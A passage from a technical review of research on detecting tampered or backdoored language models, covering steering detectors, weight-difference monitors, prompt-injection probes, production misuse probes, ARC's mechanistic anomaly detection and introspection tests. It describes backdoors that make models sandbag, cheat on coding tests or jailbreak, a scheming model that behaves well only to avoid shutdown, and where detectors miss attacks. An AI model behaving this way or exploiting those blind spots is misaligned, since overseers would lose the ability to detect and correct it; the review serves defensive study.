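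In the same experiment, a single direction associated with refusal separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. With a frame trained to make the model comply, the AUROC fell to 0.55, close to chance. A defender who uses one direction to recognise harmful requests therefore cannot assume that it will still work when an attack acts on that direction.

### Steering as drift between layers

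A defender may know that an attack will steer the model, but not in which direction. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues built a detector for this case in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026). The threat is a downloaded model whose code adds a steering vector whenever a trigger appears in the text.

The detector compares each layer's activation with the next layer's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Each layer normally adds only a modest amount to the residual stream, so activations at neighbouring layers are well aligned. An injected vector disturbs this alignment at the layer where it is added. If two activations would otherwise be identical, adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation lowers their cosine from 1 to 0.89, while a vector one-tenth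 as long lowers it only to 0.995. For weak edits, the drop in cosine is proportional to the square of the steering strength, whereas a matched filter's signal is proportional to the strength itself.

An isolation forest then learns the normal pattern of these similarities from only clean inputs. It splits the data at random and treats a point as abnormal if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. The detector used 12 similarities for BLIP, a model that matches images with text, and 108 for Qwen3-VL. The Qwen3-VL count is higher because the detector measured each of the 36 steps between layers in three ways: over the whole sequence, over the average token and at the last token.

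On BLIP, the detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%) and flagged 9.9% of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and flagged 2.6% of clean ones. The Qwen3-VL result is stronger because the researchers set the threshold on 500 clean inputs and measured false positives on another 500. But the clean inputs came from the task being audited, so the false positive rate could be higher in a service with mixed traffic.

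Briglia and colleagues also traced each alarm back to the part of the input that contributed most to it. On Qwen3-VL, this identified the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases, and deleting that word cleared the alarm in 491. An operator could use this method to find the trigger, which isn't possible with an anomaly score alone. They tested only backdoors that add the vector at one layer, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the detector could weaken its signal.

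### Directions taken from weight changes

To find a backdoor's direction without triggered inputs, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look in the weights. Their method works when someone has fine-tuned a public model and the original is still available for comparison. For a weight matrix in the network, they compute the difference between the two versions and split it with a singular value decomposition:

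ΔW = W_tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂r₂ᵀ + …

When an activation a enters this part of the network, the fine-tuned version adds the following to what the original would have produced:

ΔW·a = σ₁(r₁ᵀa)u₁ + σ₂(r₂ᵀa)u₂ + …

Each term adds a vector along a fixed direction uᵢ. The vector's size depends on how well the incoming activation matches rᵢ and on σᵢ, which measures how strongly fine-tuning changed that connection. If a backdoor is one of the main things the model learned in fine-tuning, its effect should appear along one of the directions with a large σᵢ. The defender can find those directions without knowing the trigger or seeing any of the training data.

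The monitor takes the top 20 directions from each of the two matrices in a layer that write to the residual stream, which gives 40 directions per layer, or 1,120 for a 28-layer model. For each direction, it records the highest and lowest cosine similarity seen in normal traffic. If any token's similarity falls outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the input and widens the range to include it. The reported detection rates therefore apply to a trigger's first appearance.

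The false positive rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. If the inputs come from the same distribution, the nth one has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. With 1,120 directions, this bound drops below 1% only after about 224,000 inputs. The actual rate can fall faster, because one unusual input may set records along several directions at once.

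Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of backdoor and training method. In eight, the monitor flagged 93 to 100% of triggered responses, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, and 27% when it was limited to flagging them before the model began its answer. They attribute the lower detection rate to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the calibration data. The normal ranges had presumably widened to include the trigger. Detection improved greatly when they repeated the test with rarer words.

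The same paper tested whether direction matters on real activations, and found that using it helped a lot on three backdoored models but little on two others. The researchers' monitor caught 98.7 to 100% of triggered prompts across the five models, with a false positive rate under 2%. A monitor that measures only the size, not the direction, of the difference between the two models' activations caught 97% and 96% on two of the models at a 2% false positive rate, but only 52%, 20% and 12% on the other three.

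They also tried principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation in the activations. It separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but failed when the data included only 10. Data from a real service would probably include even fewer triggered prompts.

Detection was less consistent for other kinds of fine-tuning. When developers had trained models to forget certain topics, the monitor flagged 91% and 95% of responses to questions about those topics on two models, but 36% on a third. The method also needs the original model, because decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly gave perfect detection on some models and near-random results on others. An intruder who edits activations during a run leaves the weights unchanged, so the weight difference does not reveal the direction of that edit.

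### Prompt injection as a change of task

Prompt injections have no single steering vector, because the hidden instruction can ask for anything. They do have a common effect, which is that the model takes on a task its user did not set. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used this to build an early activation detector for injections. It runs the model on the user's request alone and records the activation at the last token. It then runs the model on the request together with the external text, such as an email or a search result, and subtracts the first activation from the second:

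difference = h(request and external text) − h(request alone)

A linear probe classifies this difference as clean or injected. Because the probe has to work for any request, the user's own request would add noise, and subtraction removes much of it. To strengthen the signal, the researchers also added a prompt asking the model to list the tasks it is about to carry out, but later found that this might not be necessary.

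The probe's training examples contained only harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions and translation. The test examples included malicious instructions, jailbreaks and programming tasks, none of which appeared in training. On all six models, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at its best layer. On Llama-3 70B, for example, the AUROC was 0.67 at the first layer, 0.994 at layer 15 and 0.933 at the last.

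A probe could do well on such a test by detecting any question or abrupt change of subject. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked this by writing clean passages that contained the same questions as the injected ones, but as a natural part of the text. On Phi-3 3.8B, probes on the early layers did little better than chance, while probes on layers from the middle onwards still scored 0.989 to 0.997. The activations in those later layers evidently differ between a question that belongs to the text and a request for the model to answer it.

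The probe's AUROC fell to 0.934 on a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, several languages, computer code and subtler wording. A commercial text classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959. After retraining on data of the same kind, the probe reached 0.989. Even with an AUROC this high, a detector can miss many injections at the low false positive rates a busy service needs. If the scores for clean and injected text were Gaussian with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.989 would mean catching about 56% of injections at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.934 would mean catching about 17%.

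The detector responds to injected instructions whether or not the model obeys them, which makes it useful as an early warning. But it also assumes that external text must never contain instructions for the model, which is wrong when a user legitimately tells an assistant to "do what this email asks." The probe also needs examples of injections to train on, while the layer-by-layer fingerprinting of Min and colleagues does not.

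### Probes in live products

Developers have made the most progress on probes that detect misuse. Their published work describes supervised detectors trained on examples of the requests or answers they should catch.

Google's probes for cyberattack requests read only the user's input. Kramár and colleagues improved the probes' performance on long prompts by having each component take the single highest-scoring token instead of an average. This avoided training on long prompts, which would have cost more than ten times as much. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini gave a lower error rate than either one alone, although the error bars were wide. The probes did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

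Anthropic's results suggest another reason to combine the two kinds of monitor. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so the probe and the classifier could each catch some of what the other missed. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from Reflection AI, is the most detailed public account of a probe for long agent sessions. It describes a probe of about 350,000 parameters that reads the activations of the company's Beam model at every token. Unlike a simple linear probe, it carries a small memory from token to token, so an earlier message can affect how it scores a later one. A language model divided the training sessions into chunks, each containing one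 request, action or explanation, and labelled more than a million chunks. Labelling chunks instead of whole sessions trained the probe to locate the harm within a session, so it can flag a harmful request and stop flagging when the model refuses.

With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. Much of this lead may come from training, since the probe was trained specifically to detect cyber misuse and Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. On single requests outside long sessions, language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

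At the stricter setting of 1%, the probe's detection rate fell to 65%. The false positive rate also depended heavily on context. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.8% of the chunks in harmless sessions, but 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in sessions that contained harm elsewhere. On manual review, many of the latter seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source.

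Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slows the service. With 64 simultaneous users and four graphics processors, running the probe on one of the four cut the service's output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor, which the operator had to pay for, reduced the loss to 0.6%. The probe needs little computation, but holding back each token until its score arrives takes time.

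OpenAI also uses activation classifiers internally. According to SecurityWeek, its 2026 security overhaul added classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token it generates. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes automated investigators that work alongside these classifiers. Both reports are about monitoring research and internal testing, not customer products.

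Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI all use their probes to detect dangerous requests or answers, for which they can write or collect thousands of examples. None of them trained its probe to recognise edited activations.

### Edits along unlisted directions

An aimed detector can miss an attack along a direction that isn't on its list. In the Gaussian calculation, an edit with δ = 6 along a random direction typically adds only about 0.1 to any given filter's signal-to-noise ratio. Listing 1,000 directions does not help much, because nearly every other direction in a 4,096-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to all of them. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report steering had a similar weakness.

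A defender can run a general detector alongside the aimed one with little loss of sensitivity. If the two split the allowed 0.1% false positive rate equally, the matched filter catches 99.7% of edits with δ = 6 along its own direction, instead of 99.8%. The distance detector needs δ of about 17.5, instead of 17, to catch half of all edits. Together they catch weak edits along listed directions and strong edits along any direction, but they would usually miss an edit of moderate strength along an unlisted direction.

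## The case for checking why the model produced its output

Distance detectors and aimed detectors both score where an activation lies. Another approach is to check whether the model reached its output in the usual way. Paul Christiano proposed this in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when that differs from what an observer would see.

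### The diamond in the vault

Suppose an owner keeps a diamond in a vault full of cameras, and a model predicts very accurately what those cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants the diamond to stay in the vault, but the model predicts only images. The images look the same whether the diamond stays, a thief swaps it for a fake, or a thief tampers with the cameras.

ARC starts from a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was really there. The predictions in those cases follow a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show the same diamond, and the image stays constant over time. The "normal reason" for the prediction is an explanation of how the model's weights produce this pattern. If the model has learned some physics, the normal reason might be that the diamond's atoms stay in place, so the light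 they reflect looks the same in every frame.

The owner then checks whether this reason still applies to a new prediction. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays constant because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal reason no longer applies. ARC argues that it wouldn't apply even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot move them, but here somebody engineered a huge disturbance to leave the same arrangement.

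Let f(x) be a property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts an intact diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the detector has to estimate how far the normal reasons account for the difference f(x*) − E[f].

ARC objects to measuring location because a distance detector will raise a false alarm when a model handles a strange input in an ordinary way, and will miss cases where the model handles an ordinary-looking input in a strange way. ARC is most concerned about a model that behaves well in training only because it expects to be shut down otherwise, and that starts giving false answers once it is deployed. The same parts of the network may be active in both periods. In training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, but after deployment they vary because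 its strategy does. A detector that tracks what causes the answers to vary might be able to tell the two periods apart.

### Deciding which reasons are normal

A real model probably has many reasons for the same prediction, and even a carefully chosen trusted set might contain a few tampered cases. ARC's procedure allows for this with a small tolerance ε, set above the share of trusted cases that could have a bad cause. Any set of reasons that explains a fraction of at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might be the complete set of good reasons. The detector raises an alarm if at least one such set fails to explain the new case.

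Suppose the diamond appears safe in each trusted case for one of four reasons: nobody tried to steal it (90%), a lock stopped the thief (9.7%), a clever trap stopped the thief (0.2%), or someone tampered with the cameras (0.1%). With ε at 0.5%, every qualifying set must include the lock, so a new case where the lock worked passes. A qualifying set can leave out tampering or the trap, so the detector flags new cases of either, even though the trap is a legitimate defence.

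ARC considers this kind of false alarm a serious problem, because people will want capable models to find new solutions. It suggests adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When the trap works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, as in ordinary cases. When a thief fakes both readings, they agree for a different reason. The detector would therefore check why the sensors agree, not just what each one reads. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better theory of explanations.

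The procedure also needs a precise definition of an explanation. ARC has tried to formalise a kind of argument that is weaker than a proof and that new evidence can overturn, because it does not expect a proof that the weights produce the pattern. The definition must also limit how reasons can be combined. If any selection of cases could count as a "reason", then for every new case, one qualifying set would explain it and another would leave it out, so the test would be meaningless.

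ARC suggested backdoors as a practical test. A backdoored model has two known mechanisms, and the researcher knows which inputs activate the planted one. ARC expects detecting a triggered input to be far easier than finding an unknown trigger from the model alone, because the detector can examine the input as well as the model.

### Alice and Bob

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a test in which the unusual behaviour is less conspicuous than a typical backdoor. They fine-tuned "quirky" language models on question sets with two characters. The model learns to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a fixed faulty rule when it names Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes the addition task, in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. On some tasks Bob's rule often gives the right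 answer, so the output alone isn't enough to tell which process the model used.

The detector is calibrated only on Alice's answers to questions from the easiest quarter of the data, then has to distinguish Alice from Bob on questions from the hardest quarter. This imitates a supervisor who can verify a model's work on easy problems but needs to know whether it is still working normally on hard ones.

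In their first experiments, published in December 2023, the researchers obtained an average AUROC of 0.95. But every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob. A detector could get a perfect score by flagging every prompt that didn't contain Alice, without any information about how the model produced its answer.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) then created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They used four of the Alice-like names in the trusted data and kept twelve of each kind for the test. Normal and anomalous test prompts now both contained unfamiliar names, so an unfamiliar name no longer distinguished them. Detection by Mahalanobis distance got worse, often much worse, or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

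They compared several kinds of input to the detector. Plain activations were the baseline. The most mechanistic alternative was attribution patching, which estimates how much each attention head matters to the answer. It approximates the effect of replacing a head's output a with its average value ā:

effect ≈ (ā − a)ᵀ · ∂S/∂a

Here S is the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and the derivative measures how sensitive S is to the head's output. A variant called probe shift measures how the same replacements would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answer. The researchers also used normalizing flows and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation into a few active features from a large learned list.

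An "online" detector had only the trusted data, while an "offline" detector also had all the test prompts, without labels. Offline detection is easier because Bob always uses the same rule, so his prompts may all shift the activations in a similar direction. The best offline score, quantum entropy, combines Mahalanobis distance with a search for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data.

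| Input to the detector | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of features absent from trusted data | not tested | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | not tested | 0.737 |
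| Activations, offline | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its new methods consistently beat baselines that used only activations. The mechanistic features made almost no difference on Mistral and did slightly worse than plain activations on Llama.

These averages conceal large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average and the best AUROC among the online detectors for each task.

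| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88* | 1.00* | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52* | 0.58* |
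| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53* | 0.56* |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42* | 0.57* |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

\* The model had not properly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name.

Three of the five poor results on Llama have asterisks, so they aren't a fair test of the detectors. The science questions had another problem, because nearly all the easy ones had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones had the answer "false". The population task had a similar reversal, though the detectors still worked on Mistral. Sentiment is the clearest failure, because both models had learned the quirk, yet the best online detectors reached only 0.76 and 0.74. In its EleutherAI follow-up on Llama, the group concluded that these methods could fail to reliably detect anomalous behaviour of practical importance, and it then gave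 the work lower priority.

Attribution patching helped on some tasks. On the sentence-implication task with Mistral, local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution patching and 0.513 with plain activations. The two kinds of detector also made partly different errors. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.60 with those of an attribution detector and 0.97 to 0.99 with those of other detectors that used activations. But simple ways of combining the two kinds did not improve the average, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which would work on a new task.

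The successful detectors also may not have detected a change in reasoning. Johnston and colleagues found that performance depended closely on how far apart the average Alice and Bob activations were, relative to the overall spread of the data. No detector did well when this ratio (using squared distance) was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. So most of these detectors worked when the two modes occupied different places in activation space, which is also what a distance detector relies on. On modular addition with Mistral, the best detector scored 0.999 even though the model's answers barely depended on the name. It had probably detected the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than its use of Bob's rule.

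### Functional attribution

*Functional Attribution*, published in April 2026, uses influence functions instead of activations. Statisticians developed these functions to estimate how much a single training example affects a fitted model. Two examples influence each other strongly if the model handles both with the same parameters. A small change to the weights should therefore affect the model's performance on a trusted example and on a normal new example in similar ways. An output that came from a separate mechanism should respond differently.

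To test a response, the method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by taking small random steps around the trained weights. Training pressure from trusted data and a pull towards the original weights keep the copies close to the original. For each copy w, it records the loss ℓ, which measures how unlikely that copy finds the output that the original model gave. The score for an input x is the average correlation with the trusted examples z:

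score(x) = average over z of corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)]

The detector flags an input when its score is low. Suppose that four altered copies of the model change the loss on a trusted example by +2, −1, +1 and −2. If they change the loss on a new input by +3, −2, +1 and −2, the correlation is 0.97, so the model probably uses the same mechanism for both. If they change it by +1, +2, −2 and −1, the correlation is zero, and trusted examples like this one don't explain the output.

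In theory, a hidden mechanism must leave ordinary behaviour undisturbed to avoid being noticed, so it should depend mainly on directions in weight space that trusted examples hardly use. The researchers tested this on a backdoored network with about 12,500 parameters. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. They did not test it on a large language model, where the full calculation would be impractical.

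The main image test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. Its defence effectiveness rating combines the fall in the attack's success rate with the fall in accuracy on clean images:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

On the scale used to rate the defences, doing nothing scores 0.5, and cutting the attack's success by 90 percentage points while reducing clean accuracy by 5 scores 0.925. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93, and the best competing method averaged 0.83. An offline version reached 0.97. With only 0.1% poisoned, the online version's lead was smaller, at 0.63 to 0.59. For detectors that examine one input at a time, the researchers chose whichever threshold gave the highest rating. A defender without examples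 of the attack couldn't do this, so these ratings are optimistic estimates of performance in use.

In the language-model tests, the planted behaviour was an abusive reply, triggered by either a fixed keyword or a biography identifying the user as a software engineer. The table compares AUROCs.

| Trigger | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
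| Keyword, 1,024 training samples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Keyword, 4,096 training samples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Keyword, 1,024 training samples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Keyword, 4,096 training samples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The last row is the best evidence so far for ARC's argument, because the model responded unusually to an ordinary request for help from a software engineer. Functional attribution also detected a backdoor designed to evade an activation-based detector.

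The same researchers tested the method on EleutherAI's quirky addition models and got a perfect AUROC of 1.0. This result is limited evidence for the method because arithmetic was already the easiest kind of task, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the score came from an offline version of the method. They did not test it on the sentiment task, where the activation detectors had failed.

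Functional attribution is hard to use on live traffic mainly because it is slow. It runs every request through hundreds or thousands of altered copies of the model. On one H100 graphics processor, this took about 12 seconds per example for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion one, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based methods on the smaller model. The method also scores the output, so it cannot start until the model has written one. The researchers therefore suggest using a fast activation monitor on all requests and functional attribution as a second check on suspicious ones. The second check could remove the monitor's false alarms but could not catch attacks the monitor had missed.

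The method also requires trusted examples that the model is known to have handled normally, though it can still work if a few are contaminated. When the researchers put the attack's own trigger into 5% of the trusted images, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, learn a model's normal processing by training a second model to imitate it. They start with a public model that they assume is clean. Then they train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations at every layer, at the last token of about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the imitation learns the suspect's ordinary processing and not the hidden part. The anomaly score adds up the disagreement across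 layers:

score(x) = Σ over layers ℓ of [1 − cos(h_ℓ^reference(x), h_ℓ^suspect(x))]

An odd prompt gets a low score if both models process it the same way, which in principle addresses one of ARC's complaints about distance detectors. But the researchers tested the method as an audit tool, not as a live alarm. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, covering topics from cooking to politics, and checked whether the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour ranked near the top.

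The table shows results for eight of the twelve tested models. The ranking score (nDCG) is 1 when the relevant groups come first. The last two columns give the average score for triggers and for near-misses, in standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts. A near-miss resembles the trigger but doesn't set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | Trigger | Near-miss |
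|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Political slant towards federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Abusive reply to a keyword | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Jailbreak set off by a secret suffix | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
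| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

High scores on near-misses are useful to an auditor. An auditor who doesn't know about the Harry Potter backdoor can find ordinary prompts about Harry Potter near the top of the list and investigate further. In a live service, the same scores would cause false alarms. In eight of the twelve models, near-misses scored above 1.645 standard deviations, the level that would flag about 5% of ordinary prompts if the scores were Gaussian. The service would also have to run a second model of similar size on every prompt.

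Some of the rankings probably overstate how well the method works. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had specified a few prompt groups close to the triggers. In the coding case, only one group was relevant, and the suspect model's later training had been almost entirely on that kind of material. The method might therefore have detected the general effects of that training rather than cheating in particular. The censorship results were much weaker, and on DeepSeek no relevant group reached the top ten. The method also does little to help an auditor find an arbitrary password, since no ordinary prompts resemble it. In a preliminary test, attempts to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from the method also made the backdoor less reliable.

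### What is missing from these methods

ARC proposed checking an explanation of how the weights generate the normal behaviour, but none of these methods produces one. EleutherAI measured which parts of the network affected an answer, then applied ordinary outlier scores to those measurements. Functional attribution comes closest to ARC's test, because it checks whether trusted examples and the new one rely on the same parameters. But it does this by correlating losses, which doesn't identify the mechanism. Activation-matched finetuning stores the normal behaviour in a second network, which is no easier to understand than the first.

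A detector needs an explanation made of separate parts to search for a set of plausibly good reasons that fails to cover a new case, and to determine whether two sensors agree for the usual reason. In ARC's proposal, these two checks are meant to distinguish a clever defence from a fake diamond. A method that only reports a mismatch with trusted data has no comparable way to distinguish them.

The experiments also leave out most of the natural cases that ARC wanted researchers to study. In one of these, a character in a story answers a question wrongly. The model might have written the wrong answer because it could not produce the right one, or because it could but predicted that the character would not know it. The text is the same in both cases, and neither involves a planted trigger. None of the studies tested direct edits to activations during a run either, so there is no evidence yet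 on how well these methods detect such edits.

Finding explanations may be the hardest step. A participant in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation has limited capacity, and that scheming may contribute nothing to a model's measured performance. An explanation chosen for how well it accounts for that performance could therefore leave out the scheming. If a model behaves well in training only for strategic reasons, the explanation would then omit the model's decision to behave well, and the detector is supposed to notice when that decision changes.

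ARC has since moved on to more basic problems. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's new focus on predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme, "mostly on the back burner". He adds that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many of his colleagues still think it possible. ARC has kept the broader goal. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes the plan as finding mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and using them to detect misalignment.

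## The case for asking the model whether it was altered

All the detectors described so far sit outside the model and have to learn what its normal activations look like. The model's later layers already receive those activations, and they have been trained on far more text than any calibration set contains. If somebody edits the residual stream at layer 20, the later layers may respond differently than they would to an ordinary activation. Some researchers therefore ask the model whether anything has altered its state. If a model could answer reliably, the operator would not need a separate detector, and the model might also be able to describe what the edit was about.

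### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can tell when their activations have been altered. He used a method called concept injection, in which he steered a model with a vector that represents one concept and then asked the model whether it noticed.

1. Compute a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words, in much the same way as Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed theirs for London.
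2. Explain to the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
3. On an injection trial, add the word's vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer. On a control trial, add nothing.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. Have another model grade the answer. A success has to be coherent, claim a detection, name the right concept, and claim the detection before mentioning the concept.

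The order in step 5 matters because a steered model tends to talk about the injected concept, and it could then infer the injection from its own off-topic words. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in one trial with the vector for "amphitheaters". It first denied any injection, then wrote the word mid-sentence and changed its answer.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine models tested, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, though with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Some unreleased versions, trained to avoid refusals, often claimed injections that had not happened.

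Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the answers incoherent. At strengths in between, Opus 4.1 sometimes denied an injection in words that the injection had plainly influenced. For example, with the vector for "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. It also noticed random vectors far less often than concept vectors, detecting them in only 9 of 100 trials even when they were much larger.

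The wording of the question had a large effect. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only two of the 50 answers given under injection suggested that the model had noticed the concept. A live service could not use a check that gives false alarms in a fifth of untampered conversations, so the operator would have to explain the possibility of tampering each time it asked.

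### Results on open models

Lindsey ran his tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they do not cover the company's current models. Several later studies used open models, whose activations anyone can edit. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an alteration in 4 to 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 4 to 32%. Neither model did so in the control trials, but Qwen had only 30 of these and Llama 50.

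*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on the same Llama model, with vectors injected at layers 70 to 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best result on Llama at layer 30 and their worst at layer 70, so the choice of layer may explain much of the disagreement. In an attack, however, the intruder rather than the operator chooses the layer, and could pick one where the model detects little.

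The models were much worse at identifying the injected concept than at detecting an injection. At their best layers, Qwen named the right concept in 14% of trials and Llama in 13%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald found no sign that the wrong guesses were related to the injected concepts. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then often make up what it was. In another test, making the model write the concept word just before the question improved identification more than detection, which suggests the two abilities are partly separate.

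### How an injection changes the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how an injected vector leads Gemma 3 27B to answer "yes". They used transcoders, which are trained to imitate a model's feed-forward networks using many separate features. Two groups of features explained much of the behaviour.

The first group, called gates, pushes the model towards answering "no". Gates are most active when nobody has injected anything, and many of them respond to text in or just before a negative answer. The second group, called evidence carriers, is concentrated in the layers just after the injection. An evidence carrier becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in the direction it responds to. Some carriers respond to a specific topic, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to interjections and abrupt transitions.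 Hundreds of thousands of carriers each have a small effect, and together they suppress the gates. If they suppress the gates enough, the model no longer defaults to "no" and can report a detection.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Gemma reported a detection in 39.5% of trials with an injected vector. The rate fell to 10.1% when they reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection. Copying the suppressed gate values into runs without an injection produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

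A single direction that makes Gemma answer "yes" accounts for a substantial part of its detection of concept vectors, but not all of it. Macar and colleagues tested this by taking pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and steering it along the difference between them, first one way and then the other. A single "yes" direction could cause a detection only one way, but in 23.3% of pairs Gemma detected the steering both ways.

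### Preference training and refusal

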